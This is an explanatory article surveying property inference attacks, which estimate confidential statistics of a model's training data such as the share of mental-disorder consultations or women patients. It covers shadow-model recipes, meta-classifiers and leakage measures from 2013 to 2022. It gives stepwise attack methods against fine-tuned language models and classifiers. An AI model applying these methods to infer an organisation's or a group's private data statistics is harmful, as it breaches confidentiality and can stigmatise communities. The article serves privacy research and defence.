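# Can property inference attacks work on centrally trained models and at scale?

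## What property inference is and how it is carried out

Property inference is an attack on the confidentiality of training data. The attacker has some access to a trained machine-learning model, but not to its training records, and tries to work out a statistic of the whole training set. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a language model (trains an existing model further) on its own patient-doctor conversations and puts the result online as a medical assistant. An outsider has the assistant write a few thousand imaginary consultations and counts how many concern HIV. If the model has learned the mix of cases in the hospital's files, the share of imaginary consultations about HIV approximates the share in those files, which the hospital may want to keep private for fear of stigma.

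Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, ran a version of this attack using ChatDoctor, a public collection of patient–doctor dialogues. They fine-tuned Llama-3, an open language model from Meta, on 50,000 dialogues, of which 5.10% concerned mental disorders. They then gave the model three opening lines that a patient might type, generated 2,000 texts from each, and used ChatGPT to label which texts concerned mental disorders. The estimated share was off by 0.63 percentage points on average. The same procedure on Llama-3 before fine-tuning was off by 3.45 points, so the model's general knowledge of patients' complaints does not explain the accuracy.

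The quantity at stake is usually a property ratio, the share of training records that have a given attribute. Write P(x) = 1 if record x has the attribute and P(x) = 0 if it does not. For a training set of n records, the attacker wants

$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i).$$

Property inference can also target other statistics, such as the average number of connections per node in a training graph, which Suri and Evans (2021) infer in *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks*. They prefer the name "distribution inference" because they think the attacker learns about the population the data came from, and only incidentally about the sample. The difference hardly matters for ratios in large random samples. If 10,000 records are drawn from a population that is 30% female, the female share of the sample will typically be within about half a percentage point of 30%.

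### Neighbouring attacks

Several other attacks also extract information about training data from a model, and the literature has not always used distinct names for them. Membership inference tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training set. Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, give the example of a model trained on the clinical records of people with an infectious disease. Anyone who can show that a neighbour's record was in the training set learns that the neighbour was infected.

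In attribute inference, an attacker tries to learn a hidden value belonging to one person. The standard example, which *Robust Privacy* (2026) repeats, is a model that recommends doses of the blood thinner warfarin based partly on genetic markers. An attacker who knows a patient's recommended dose and some background facts can infer the markers. The term is easily confused with "property inference" because the names are similar and some older papers use "attribute inference" to mean inferring a statistic of the whole dataset.

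Training-data extraction recovers pieces of the records themselves. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System, and the models regenerated 3,192 instances of protected health information. Huang and colleagues point out that extracted records are usually a skewed selection, so counting them is a poor way to estimate proportions in the whole dataset.

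Unlike all of these, property inference usually harms the organisation that holds the data, such as the hospital above or a firm that would rather not reveal that its customers are mostly poor. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) argues that property inference poses no significant privacy risk, because it exposes no fact about any particular person. The article allows an exception where the training data cover only one or a few people, as one participant's share in a joint project might. Its argument seems right about individuals.

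Differential privacy, the standard privacy tool, does little to prevent property inference. It guarantees, usually by adding noise, that any one record barely changes the result. But *QuanText* (Wang, Lin and Fanti, 2026) explains that this noise tends to average out over many records, so the result still reflects the dataset's proportions.

### One finished model or a stream of updates

How a model is trained strongly affects what an attacker can observe. In centralised training, one party holds all the data and trains the model, and outsiders see only the finished model or its outputs. In collaborative learning, several parties train one model by exchanging updates while each keeps its own data. Federated learning is the main form of collaborative learning. *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (De Cristofaro, 2020) gives the example of the predictive keyboards that Google trains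 across millions of phones.

Collaborative training lets an attacker closely observe how other participants' data changes the model. In the simplest scheme attacked in *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (Melis, Song and colleagues, 2018), each participant downloads the current model, uses a small batch of its own data to compute how the weights should change, and sends that change to a server. The server adds up the changes and the next round begins. A participant can spy on the others by saving every version of the model, computing the difference between consecutive versions, and subtracting its own contribution, which leaves the combined changes from everyone else. With only two participants, the result reflects a single batch of the victim's data, which was 32 photographs in the face-recognition experiments.

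To interpret that remainder, the spy uses its own photographs, some with the attribute of interest and some without, and computes the update each kind would produce on the current model. It trains a classifier on these examples to tell which of the victim's updates came from photographs with the attribute. When the joint model was being trained to tell men from women, this classifier ranked batches in which everyone wore sunglasses above batches in which nobody did, with essentially no errors. Sunglasses had almost no correlation with gender in the data (−0.025), so they were a task-independent property, meaning one with no bearing on what the model is trained to predict.

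Averaging weakens the attack. With more participants, the attacker sees only the sum of their updates, and on images the attack by Melis and colleagues performed worse beyond about a dozen participants. In federated learning with model averaging, each participant trains on its entire local dataset before sending anything, which hides the individual batches.

In centralised training, every record affects the weights, but an outsider sees only the final model, with no earlier version to subtract from it and no batches to compare. One photograph is 3% of a batch of 32, but less than 0.01% of the 13,233 images in the face dataset that Melis and colleagues used. A proportion does not shrink in this way as the dataset grows. For example, 30% of the photographs can show people in glasses whether there are 300 photographs or 3 million.

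The sunglasses result concerns a property unrelated to the model's task, but it comes from collaborative learning on a small dataset. The mental-disorder estimate comes from a centrally trained model with eight billion parameters, but the fine-tuning set was modest and the property is related to the task, since a medical chatbot is trained to discuss illness. Neither result answers De Cristofaro's 2020 question of whether such attacks work outside collaborative learning and at scale, and the definition of "attack" is still in dispute.

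### What the attacker can reach

Researchers classify attackers by their access to the target model, the model whose training data the attacker wants to learn about. A white-box attacker can see the weights, for example by downloading an open model or owning a phone that has the model stored on it. A black-box attacker can only send queries and read the answers, which may be generated text, a probability for each label, or just the most likely label.

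The grey-box attacker falls between them. This attacker can also only query the model, but knows the training procedure and has auxiliary data, which resemble the target's training set. Huang and colleagues assume their grey-box attacker knows which pretrained model was used, the fine-tuning method and the size of the training set.

Sources use "white-box" and "black-box" differently, which matters when comparing results. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, reserves "white-box" for full knowledge of the system, including its training data. An attacker with that knowledge would have no need for property inference. *Distribution inference risks* (2022) describes "black-box" attacks that read only a model's outputs but rely on copies of the target built with the same architecture and training settings. By the definitions above, those are grey-box attacks, and someone with only a web browser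 could not run them.

The kind of model matters as much as the attacker's access to it. A discriminative model predicts a label from an input, such as whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog. It learns p(y|x), the probability of label y given input x. A generative model learns the distribution of the data itself and can produce new examples, such as new pictures of cats, so an attacker can estimate its training ratio by counting samples. A cat-or-dog classifier produces no photographs to count, so any trace of its training ratio has to be in its weights or in slight shifts of its predictions.

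A fine-tuned language model can be generative or closer to discriminative, depending on which part of the dialogue it is trained to predict. If it is trained on the whole dialogue, it learns to write patients' questions as well as doctors' answers. If it is trained to predict only the answers, the share of women is much harder to estimate by counting, because a patient's sex mostly shows in the question. For an older Llama model, the counting attack's average error on this share was under 3 percentage points with whole-dialogue training and over 17 with answer-only training.

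### The shadow-model recipe

When counting fails, attackers train shadow models, which imitate the target, on data whose property ratio they know. They use these models to learn how the ratio affects a finished model. This in effect restores the comparison that centralised training removed. Huang and colleagues used the following version to estimate the share of women among patients.

1. Choose a range of candidate ratios. They took seven: 20%, 30%, and so on up to 80% women.
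2. For each ratio, draw several training sets from the auxiliary data, each as large as the target's (here 6,500 dialogues) and each with exactly that share of women. They drew five or six per ratio.
3. Fine-tune a model on each set in the same way as the target. This gives 35 to 42 shadow models.
4. Reduce each shadow model to a short list of numbers, its features. Here these were word frequencies: generate about 100,000 texts per prompt, and record what share of them contain "her", "himself", "ovaries" and other words whose frequency tracks the ratio.
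5. Train a meta-classifier, a further model that takes the features and predicts the ratio.
6. Extract the same features from the target model and feed them to the meta-classifier. Its output is the estimate.

As a simplified example, suppose the attack uses only the word "her", which appears in 10% of the texts from shadow models at the 20% ratio and 40% of the texts from those at 80%, with a linear increase in between. If the word appears in 25% of the target's texts, the estimate is 50% women. The repeats in step 2 are needed because models with the same ratio still differ, due to the random choice of records and the randomness of training, and the meta-classifier has to learn how much of this variation to ignore.

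The same method works for classifiers with other features. *Lessons Learned* (Stock, Wettlaufer and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with a network that detects smiles, trained on 50,000 photographs. To find out whether the ratio of men to women in the photographs was 70:30 or 50:50, the attacker trains shadow models on both kinds of data and uses their weights as features. The neurons within a fully connected layer have no natural order, so two networks can compute the same function with their weights arranged differently. A good meta-classifier therefore treats each layer as an unordered set.

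The shadow attack depends on the auxiliary data. Huang and colleagues assume that the attacker's dialogues differ from the hospital's only in the share of women, so that female patients in one set write like female patients in the other. This assumption favors the attacker. They did not attempt the shadow attack for the three diagnoses in their study, because matching auxiliary data on several properties at once was too difficult.

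The attack can also be less accurate when the attacker doesn't know the base model. Using shadow models built from Llama-3 to attack an older Llama trained only on doctors' answers raised the error at true ratios of 30% and 70% from about 7 points to about 20. Every shadow model also needs its own training run. A university group can afford forty fine-tuning runs, but not forty pretraining runs of a frontier language model.

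### Two ways of keeping score

Most early work scores attacks with a guessing game, which Suri and Evans formalized. The attacker names two candidate distributions. The trainer secretly flips a coin to pick one, draws a dataset from it, trains a model on that dataset and gives the model to the attacker, who guesses which distribution was used. In their example, the model is a company's spam filter, and the attacker tries to tell whether 80% or 50% of its training emails were negative in tone, which might hint at a bad quarter before the company publishes its accounts.

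Guessing blindly gives 50% accuracy. The attacker's advantage is the gap between how often they answer "80%" when it is true and how often they answer it when it is false, so someone who is right three times in four, whichever distribution the coin picked, has an advantage of 0.5. (Suri and Evans also convert such scores into an equivalent number of leaked records, n_leaked.)

An attack's accuracy means little without the two ratios it was tested on, because distinguishing 20% from 90% is far easier than distinguishing 20% from 30%. Suri and Evans note that much of the work before theirs showed meaningful success only when one of the ratios was 0% or 100%. The game also assumes that the attacker starts with two specific hypotheses, whereas an outsider curious about a hospital probably has none.

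The alternative is to estimate the ratio directly and report the mean absolute error, which is the average gap in percentage points between the estimated and true ratios. This is closer to what a real attacker wants, but it also needs a baseline. Salem and colleagues recommend comparing any attack with what the attacker could achieve from prior knowledge without the model.

For the share of women, Huang and colleagues tested true ratios of 30%, 50% and 70%. Guessing 50% every time would give an average error of 13.3 points, which is better than the error of over 17 points for the model trained only on answers. A constant guess is even more accurate for a rare property. When the true share of mental disorders is 5.10%, an attack with an error of 5 points does about as well as answering "zero".

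## 2013 to 2020: the first attacks and the question they left open

Property inference began with centrally trained models. In *Hacking Smart Machines with Smarter Ones*, Ateniese, Felici and colleagues (2013) imagined a firm whose speech recogniser performs worse than a rival's, although both use the same published algorithms. The rival's advantage must then come from its training data. The firm wants to know what those data contain, for example whether most of the recordings came from women or from people with strong accents. It can buy a copy of the rival's software and extract the model, which gives it white-box access.

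Ateniese and colleagues devised the shadow-model method to answer such questions. Their meta-classifier was a decision tree, which compares input values with a series of thresholds, and it gave a yes-or-no prediction of whether the training set had the property.

### Accents and network traffic

The first target was a speech recogniser built from hidden Markov models, then the standard technique. Such a recogniser models each phoneme (a unit of sound, such as the "th" in "thin") as a chain of states, with bell curves for the sound measurements expected in each state. Ateniese and colleagues used 11,137 English recordings from VoxForge, an open collection, to train some recognisers only on speakers of Indian English and others only on speakers with different accents. They then gave the decision tree the means and variances of the bell curves.

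Each test case was one phoneme from one recogniser. The tree classified 922 of 1,016 cases correctly, or 91%, whereas always answering "not Indian" would have scored 76%. With only the five phonemes whose curves differed most between the accents, the tree classified 306 of 314 cases correctly.

The second target was a support vector machine that distinguished web traffic from DNS traffic (the look-ups that turn a site's name into a network address). The team built 70 training sets. In half of them, all the web traffic went to Google's search engine, and in the other half none did. The meta-classifier detected the difference with about 95% accuracy, but this result is weaker evidence of leakage through weights than it seems. A support vector machine stores the training records closest to the boundary between its two classes. The meta-classifier took those records as input, so the attacker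 was partly reading the training data directly.

All these training sets were extreme, with the property either everywhere or nowhere. Ateniese and colleagues acknowledged that classifiers trained this way would probably perform badly and that vendors would be unlikely to sell them. They had no legal permission to attack a commercial product, so they used open-source tools with the same kind of model as Dragon NaturallySpeaking, a popular dictation program. They also ran an early test of differential privacy as a defence, adding the required noise to a traffic classifier that works by clustering. The cluster centres were still in visibly different places depending on whether the training data included Google traffic.

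### Neurons without an order

The 2013 recipe does not carry over easily to neural networks, which have many more parameters and no fixed place for any particular piece of information. Ganju, Wang and Yang (2018), in *Property Inference Attacks on Fully Connected Neural Networks*, made the problem more tractable by dealing with the order of the neurons. Consider a network with one hidden layer, which computes

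$$f(x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2.$$

Here x is the input, W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, b₁ and b₂ are offsets, and σ is a function that acts on each neuron separately. Each row of W₁ holds the incoming weights of one hidden neuron, and the matching column of W₂ holds its outgoing weights. Swapping two rows of W₁, along with the matching entries of b₁ and columns of W₂, doesn't change what the network computes. A layer of 10 neurons therefore has about 3.6 million equivalent orderings, and a layer of 32 has more than 10³⁵.

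Training starts from random weights, so which neuron learns which feature depends on chance. If a high share of women in the training photographs strengthens a neuron that responds to long hair, that could be neuron 3 in one shadow model and neuron 27 in the next. A meta-classifier that reads the weights as one long list would have to learn to recognize the signal separately in each position. This takes more examples, and the attacker has to train another shadow model for each one.

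Ganju's master's thesis, *Inferring properties of neural networks with intelligent designs* (2018), compared three remedies: sorting the weights into a standard order, treating the network as a graph, and treating it as a group of sets. All three made the attack more effective, and sets worked best. A weakness of sorting is that a slight change in training can reverse the order of two similar neurons.

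A function of a set must give the same result in whatever order one lists the members. The usual way to build such a function is to pass each neuron's weights v through the same small network φ, add up the results, and feed the total to a second network ρ:

$$F(\{v_1,\dots,v_m\}) = \rho\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m}\phi(v_i)\Big).$$

For example, let φ return a pair of numbers, the sum of a neuron's weights and its largest weight. A neuron with weights (2, −1) gives (1, 2), and one with weights (0, 3) gives (3, 3). These pairs add up to (4, 5) in either order. In a real attack, φ and ρ are learned from the shadow models, so that the totals capture whatever varies with the property. Deeper networks need more care, because reordering the neurons in one layer also reorders the incoming weights of every neuron in the next.

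Ganju and colleagues tried the attack on two practical cases. In the first, a network that recognises smiling faces leaked information about how attractive the people in its training photographs were. In the second, the target model detected Bitcoin mining from a computer's performance counters, which count low-level processor events. The attack inferred whether the training logs came from machines patched against Meltdown and Spectre, two serious processor flaws. Knowing that a company's machines lacked the patches would help an intruder.

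The networks were small. Melis and colleagues described them as relatively shallow and the data (handwritten digits, census tables and the counters) as simple. Suri and Evans later called the targets of the early attacks "toy-like" and found no earlier success against a realistic deep network. But according to *Manipulating Transfer Learning for Property Inference* (Tian, 2023), all later white-box attacks in this line of work relied on treating neurons as a set, including those tested on larger centrally trained classifiers.

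Berthold (2025), in *Property Inference Attacks with Fully-Connected Neural Networks*, adapted the 2018 meta-classifier and criticized the early work on two grounds. A yes-or-no answer, such as "more men than women", gives the attacker little information. The early attacks also assumed auxiliary data distributed very much like the target's, which a real attacker may not have.

### What single batches reveal

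While Ganju's group was studying finished networks, Melis and colleagues attacked the stream of updates in collaborative learning. These updates are informative because of how a network learns. Let h be the features that a layer receives, W its weights, h′ = Wh its output, and E the network's error on a record. The update to the weights is proportional to

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial W} = \frac{\partial E}{\partial h'}\,h^{\top},$$

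which is the error signal from the layer above multiplied by the features themselves. Anyone who obtains the update for a batch therefore holds a blend of the features of the records in it.

Text models leak information in a simpler way. Their first layer stores a list of numbers for each word, and a batch changes only the entries for the words it contains, so an attacker can see which words were in the batch. Melis and colleagues demonstrated this on Yelp reviews of medical practices, using a joint model that predicted the review score. The attacker could infer the doctor's specialty almost perfectly from words such as "pregnancy" and "cardiologist".

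They scored most attacks by AUC, the probability that the attacker's classifier gives a higher score to a random batch with the property than to a random batch without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. They tried 16 pairings of a task with a property on face photographs. The AUC was between 0.91 and 1.0 in every one, although no property had a correlation above 0.16 with the task's labels.

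In those tests, either everyone in a batch had the property or nobody did, much as in the training sets of 2013. Inference was harder on mixed batches but still possible. When photographs of one person made up half a batch, the AUC was above 0.8 for three of the five people tested. For Yelp reviews, it was above 0.95 even when the author to be identified had written only 30% of the batch.

The attacker could also tell when a property appeared in the victim's data, which can't be learned from the finished model alone. In one experiment, the data included photographs of a certain person only in some rounds of training, and the attacker's scores rose in those rounds. A rise just after the victim returned from a trip would suggest that the victim met that person there.

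The multi-party experiments used between 4 and 30 participants, and only the attacker and one victim had data with the property. On photographs, the AUC was still around 0.8 with 12 participants and declined with more. The attack on review authors weakened less as the number of participants grew. For some authors it was almost as strong with 30 participants, probably because those authors used distinctive combinations of words. When participants sent only the result of training on their whole local dataset, the attack worked less consistently. With three or five participants, the attacker could detect two people who each made up 80% of the victim's photographs, but the same method failed for two others.

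Melis and colleagues plotted how each layer of a jointly trained gender classifier represented the photographs. The last layer grouped them by gender, as expected, but the lower layers grouped them by race, which the model had not been trained to identify. A centrally trained classifier probably forms similar groupings, which remain in its finished weights. However, these groupings do not necessarily reveal what proportion of the training photographs showed people of each race. The classifier might form the same groupings whether 10% or 60% of the photographs showed Black people.

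### A narrow definition of a breach

De Cristofaro, who had worked on this attack with Melis, used it in his 2020 survey to define what should count as property inference. He observed that a useful classifier has to reveal something about its classes. If a face-recognition model has a class for Bob, and Bob always wears glasses, anyone who probes the model can discover the glasses, because they are part of what Bob looks like. De Cristofaro doubted that a good classifier could or should hide such facts.

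In his view, inferring a property is a breach only if the property holds for some of the training inputs but not for the class as a whole, and the leak is more serious if the property is unrelated to what the model predicts. If Bob's photographs help to train a model that tells men from women, the task doesn't require the model to reveal that Alice appears in some of them or whether the people in them wear glasses.

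By this standard, De Cristofaro knew of only one real attack, the one on collaborative learning. He left open whether such attacks "are possible, as per our definition, in non collaborative learning settings and at scale". He also asked whether a defence could stop them in collaborations with few participants.

*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro, 2020) soon gave a discouraging answer to the second question. It tested two ways of adding noise. If each participant adds noise to protect its own records, the attack still works. If the server adds enough noise to mask any one participant's whole contribution, this can in theory stop the attack, but it makes the model less accurate. With ten participants and strong noise, the joint model told men from women with only 57% accuracy. Weaker noise raised that to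 83% but cut the attack's accuracy only from 87% to 85%.

Researchers had already attacked centrally trained models in 2013 and 2018, and De Cristofaro discussed both papers. He set the earlier one aside because its attacks recover characteristics of a class, which is largely right. When all the web traffic in a training set goes to Google, Google traffic is what the class "web" consists of. Similarly, a speech recogniser models how phonemes sound, and if every speaker is Indian, every phoneme has that accent. But the accent is a class characteristic here only because the training sets were all-or-nothing. Ateniese and colleagues did not try a mixed corpus, such as one with 30% Indian speakers, in which some inputs would have the accent and others would not.

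The 2018 work is harder to dismiss. De Cristofaro wrote that the properties it inferred "may or may not be correlated with the main task", yet on the next page he counted only the collaborative attack. The mining detector is the clearest counterexample. Mining Bitcoin is the same activity whether or not the machine is patched, so the patch is not characteristic of either class. Attractiveness is a weaker example, because people may judge smiling faces more attractive.

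One could still object that the patches change how a processor runs, and therefore its counter readings, so a detector trained on patched machines may need a different boundary between mining and other work. In that case, patching would be uncorrelated with mining but would still affect how best to detect it. "Unrelated to the task" can therefore mean either that the property is uncorrelated with the label or that it makes no difference to the best possible predictions. Theoretical work from 2021 and 2022 suggests that this distinction matters a great deal as training sets grow. Under the first meaning, at least one attack of the kind De Cristofaro was asking about already existed, on a small scale.

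### Whose secret is it?

De Cristofaro's survey treats property inference as a threat to the people whose data went into the model. His example of Alice fits that description, but a ratio doesn't, because it isn't about any particular person. The survey also mentions that "singling out" is one way to identify a person under the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, and a ratio doesn't single anyone out.

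*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* argues that property inference is not a significant privacy risk. The article is partly a complaint about EU rules, which it says treat releasing a model as comparable to releasing the data. It argues that this pushes developers towards differential privacy, which can reduce accuracy by more than ten percentage points. It discusses examples of inferred properties, such as the Google traffic and an image generator trained mainly on pictures of white men, and accepts that disclosing these might embarrass the model's producer. But it argues that an attacker who wants to know a particular patient's illness would do better to use membership inference, testing the patient's record with each possible diagnosis filled in.

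Organisations have secrets too, and the 2013 attack was already about trade secrets. Suri and Evans mention that a fraud detector might reveal a firm's transaction volume, and Berthold suggests that a company might learn which sales channel a competitor relies on most. In these cases the data's owner loses confidentiality, which trade-secret law and contracts seem better suited to protect than data-protection law.

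Groups are a harder case. Suppose a clinic serves one small neighbourhood, and its model reveals that a third of the consultations concern addiction. Nobody learns which residents are addicted, but landlords and employers may suspect all of them. This harms people rather than a firm, even though nobody is singled out. Berthold also warns that an attacker who infers many properties of a dataset might work out where it came from, which could make it easier to connect the data with particular people.

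Property inference can also serve the public because, as Suri and Evans point out, it can reveal that a model was trained on biased data, which the owner might prefer to hide.

The article's practical concern about differential privacy does not depend on who is right about harm. Noise that protects single records does little to hide the proportion of records with a given property, so property inference is a poor reason for regulators to require differential privacy. The stronger noise that masks a participant's whole contribution has no direct counterpart when one organisation owns all the data, because the property to be hidden then describes the entire training set.

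### Three questions in one

De Cristofaro's open question is whether property inference attacks can work at scale on centrally trained models when the property is independent of the task. A full answer would need a single experiment that meets all three conditions, but each of the early attacks met only some of them.

| Attack | Centrally trained target | Task-independent property | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
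| Ateniese and colleagues | Yes | No, given the all-or-nothing training sets | 11,137 recordings; older, simpler kinds of model |
| Ganju and colleagues | Yes | In some cases, if it means uncorrelated with the label | Small networks and simple data |
| Melis and colleagues | No | Yes | 1,412 to 18,809 records per dataset; at most 30 participants |

"At scale" is ambiguous, and De Cristofaro did not define it. He may have meant the number of contributors, since just before posing the question he noted that the collaborative attack quickly loses accuracy as participants join. Thirty participants is few when some federated systems have millions. But the attack loses accuracy because everyone's updates are added together, and an attacker on a centrally trained model never sees such updates. The loss is therefore not evidence about how well central attacks work on large datasets.

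The number of contributors can still matter in central training if the attacker wants to learn about only one of them. Suppose fifty hospitals pool equal numbers of records, and half of one hospital's patients have a condition that is absent everywhere else. Only 1% of the pooled records then show the condition. An attacker would have to detect such a small proportion and then somehow attribute it to the right hospital.

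Scale can also mean the number of records. A ratio can stay the same as a dataset grows, but its effect on the trained model may change. More data reduces the random variation between models, which should make a difference in ratio easier to detect. But it also brings a classifier closer to the best possible predictions, and if those are the same at every ratio, the differences between models trained at different ratios may shrink.

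The size of the target model mainly affects how much computation the attack needs, since every shadow model has to be as large as the target and the meta-classifier has more weights to process. Even with the modest networks of 2018, Melis and colleagues had to condense the updates before classifying them, because each update contained as many numbers as the model had weights. An attack that only queries the model doesn't process its weights, but the attacker still has to train any shadow models it uses.

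## 2021 to 2022: what a model can leak in principle as its training data grows

Researchers had tried the early attacks only on small models and datasets, so the results could not show whether a property ratio becomes easier or harder to infer as the training set grows. Two papers from 2021 and 2022 supplied most of the theory needed to answer this. Suri and Evans formally defined the guessing game and proposed a unit for measuring leakage. *Distribution inference risks* then identified three reasons why a trained model would depend on the ratio, and more training data affects each one differently.

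### The game in formal terms

The game starts from a distribution D of labelled records, such as emails marked as spam or not spam, which both the trainer and the attacker know. Two functions, G₀ and G₁, alter D in the two ways that the attacker wants to tell apart. For a property ratio, altering D means reweighting it. If p(x|1) describes records with the property and p(x|0) records without it, the version with ratio α is

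$$\rho_\alpha(x) = \alpha\,p(x\mid 1) + (1-\alpha)\,p(x\mid 0).$$

Emails with a negative tone look the same in G_0(D) and G_1(D), and only their share differs. The trainer flips a coin to choose b = 0 or b = 1, draws a dataset S from G_b(D), and trains a model M on it. The attacker can use M but never sees S, and outputs b̂, a guess at b.

The attacker's advantage is |Pr[b̂ = 1 | b = 1] − Pr[b̂ = 1 | b = 0]|. If one of the two ratios is zero, the attacker is testing whether the property occurs in the data at all. *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning* (2025) treats this as a special case of property inference.

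The game does not take the model's task into account. If a model is trained to recognise Bob, an attacker can win by learning from it that Bob wears glasses, which De Cristofaro would not count as a breach. Winning is therefore not enough to answer his question, which also depends on how the property relates to the task.

*Distribution inference risks* extended the game from two candidates to any number. The trainer draws an index r at random from a set R, then draws the training data from the corresponding distribution. To model an attacker who estimates a ratio, let R be all the numbers from 0 to 1. The attacker's guess r̂ is scored by its distance from r, and the advantage is the expected improvement over the best guess without the model:

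$$\mathrm{Adv} = \mathbb{E}\big[d_0 - |r-\hat r|\big].$$

Here d₀ is the average error of that blind guess. If all ratios are equally likely, the best blind guess is 50%, which is off by 25 points on average. An attack with an average error of 10 points therefore has an advantage of 0.15.

This baseline is too easy to beat if the attacker already knows that the property is rare.

### Measuring a leak in records

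Because accuracy depends on how far apart the two ratios are, Suri and Evans proposed comparing the attacker with someone who draws records directly from the training distribution. Their measure, n_leaked, is meant to be the number of records this person would need to learn as much as the attacker does.

They first proved a limit on how well anyone can tell two ratios apart from n records. Call the smaller ratio u and the larger one v, and let q be the larger of two fractions:

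$$q = \max\left(\frac{u}{v},\; \frac{1-v}{1-u}\right).$$

The accuracy ω of any test is then at most

$$\omega \le \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\sqrt{1-q^{\,n}}.$$

Treating this as an equation and solving for n gives the formula in their theorem:

$$n_{\text{leaked}} = \frac{\log\big(4\omega(1-\omega)\big)}{\log q}.$$

For example, Suri, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Dissecting Distribution Inference*, attacked classifiers that predict income from census data. Their attack was 89.8% accurate at distinguishing training sets that were 50% women from ones that were 20% women. Here q is the larger of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The numerator is log(4 × 0.898 × 0.102) = log 0.366 = −1.004, and the denominator is log 0.625 = −0.470, so n_leaked is about 2.1 records.

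Two records is the minimum number needed to match the attack's accuracy, because the formula comes from an upper limit on accuracy. Suri and Evans describe the measure as an equivalence, but Suri and colleagues later described it as a minimum. The number actually needed can be much higher. Someone who draws two records and guesses "50%" if either is a woman will be right only about 70% of the time. An exact calculation shows that even the best test needs 16 records to reach 89.8%.

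The gap is much wider for similar ratios. In Suri and Evans's example of telling 50% from 52% with 95% accuracy, the formula gives about 42 records, but the best possible test needs roughly 6,800. The proof treats every record as if it were as strong evidence for the right answer as the most helpful kind of record. But records with the property are evidence for one ratio and records without it are evidence for the other, so the evidence nearly cancels when the ratios are close. The measure can still rank two attacks on the same pair of ratios, but it is unreliable for comparing results across different pairs, which was its main purpose.

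For an attacker who estimates the ratio directly, Suri and Evans derived a simpler formula, with ω now standing for the average squared error:

$$n_{\text{leaked}} = \frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{\omega}.$$

This one is exact because its right-hand side comes from the sampling error of a proportion. If the true ratio is 50% and the attacker is typically off by 5 points, the attack is as accurate as sampling 0.25/0.0025 = 100 records. However, a lucky blind guess also scores well. Even guessing 50% when the truth is 30% gives 0.21/0.04, or about 5 records, without any access to the model. Scores this low need a comparison with blind guessing before they count as evidence of a leak.

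The comparison with direct sampling also shows how more data could help an attacker. Even if a model revealed its entire training set of 100 records, the best test could tell a population share of 50% from one of 52% with only 58% accuracy, because the sample is too noisy. With 10,000 records, the accuracy would be 98%. A larger training set therefore allows a more precise estimate of the population share, but how much this helps an attacker depends on how much of that information reaches the model.

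### When the ratio changes the best predictions

The first cause of leakage described in *Distribution inference risks* is a difference between the two candidate distributions in the expected label given the features, E[Y|X]. For a yes-or-no label, this is the probability of "yes" among records with the features X. An ideal model would predict this value, so a good model trained on one distribution has to differ from a good model trained on the other.

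In the paper's example, a shop that sells surfboards trains a model to predict what customers will buy, using the time of year as a feature. A competitor wants to know where the customers live. If they live in the northern hemisphere, the model will learn that surfboards sell in June, July and August. If they live in the southern hemisphere, it will learn the opposite pattern. In a linear regression, the estimated coefficients converge on the true ones as the number of records grows. Since the true coefficients differ between the hemispheres, more data makes the leak clearer.

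Changing a property ratio does not always change E[Y|X]. An appendix to the paper shows that the effect depends on whether the property is one of the model's inputs. Suppose a model predicts income and sex is an input. Reweighting the data to include more women does not change how income depends on the other features among women or among men, so the ideal predictions stay the same. If sex is not an input, the ideal prediction for a given set of features may be an average over the women and men who share them, with weights that depend on the ratio. Deleting a sensitive column from the data can therefore cause the model to leak that property's ratio.

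This also bears on the detector of Bitcoin mining that Ganju and colleagues attacked in 2018, where the property was whether the machines had certain security patches. The following numbers are an original illustration and not measurements. Suppose half of all sessions involve mining, whether or not the machine has the patches. A certain processor counter reads "high" in 80% of mining sessions on any machine. In other sessions it reads "high" 20% of the time on unpatched machines and 40% of the time on patched ones. If a share s of the machines are patched, the probability that a session with a high reading involves mining is

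$$\frac{0.8}{0.8 + 0.2 + 0.2s} = \frac{0.8}{1+0.2s}.$$

This is 80% if no machines are patched, 73% if half are, and 67% if all are. Patching has no correlation with the label, yet it changes the best predictions, and no amount of extra data will hide it. A property can therefore be uncorrelated with the label without being fully independent of the task. Whether this kind of leak survives at scale depends on whether the property changes the best predictions.

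*Distribution inference risks* tested the idea on synthetic data. Each record had four features drawn from bell curves, and a randomly generated neural network with 32 hidden neurons computed the label. The second candidate distribution used a copy of that network with small random changes to its weights. The paper trained 1,024 target models, each on 2,048 fresh records, and attacked them with the white-box method of Ganju and colleagues and with a black-box method that uses a model's answers to 1,024 random queries.

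Both attacks became more accurate as the two label-generating networks differed more. The team then held that difference fixed and stopped training at various points, and the target models that fitted their data better leaked more. The trainer's goals of accuracy and secrecy conflict directly here, which the paper calls "a no-free-lunch situation".

One partial defence is to ignore features whose relation to the label varies between populations. The team tested this against a related attack, used to infer whether a particular party contributed data. Each of the four parties had 512 records. One feature caused the label in the same way for every party. A second feature was an effect of the label, and was less closely related to it for some parties than for others.

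A model that used both features revealed much more about the fourth party's participation than a model that used only the cause. But the cause-only model was less accurate on data like its training data, since it ignored a useful feature. It also didn't stop the attack completely, because with finite data its estimates still contained chance errors, which tended to be larger when the fourth party's records were missing.

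### Models too simple for their data

If the ideal predictions are the same at every ratio, a perfect model would reveal nothing about the ratio, but a real one may be unable to represent them. *Distribution inference risks* calls this a wrong inductive bias, meaning that the choice of model or training method rests on an assumption that is false for the data.

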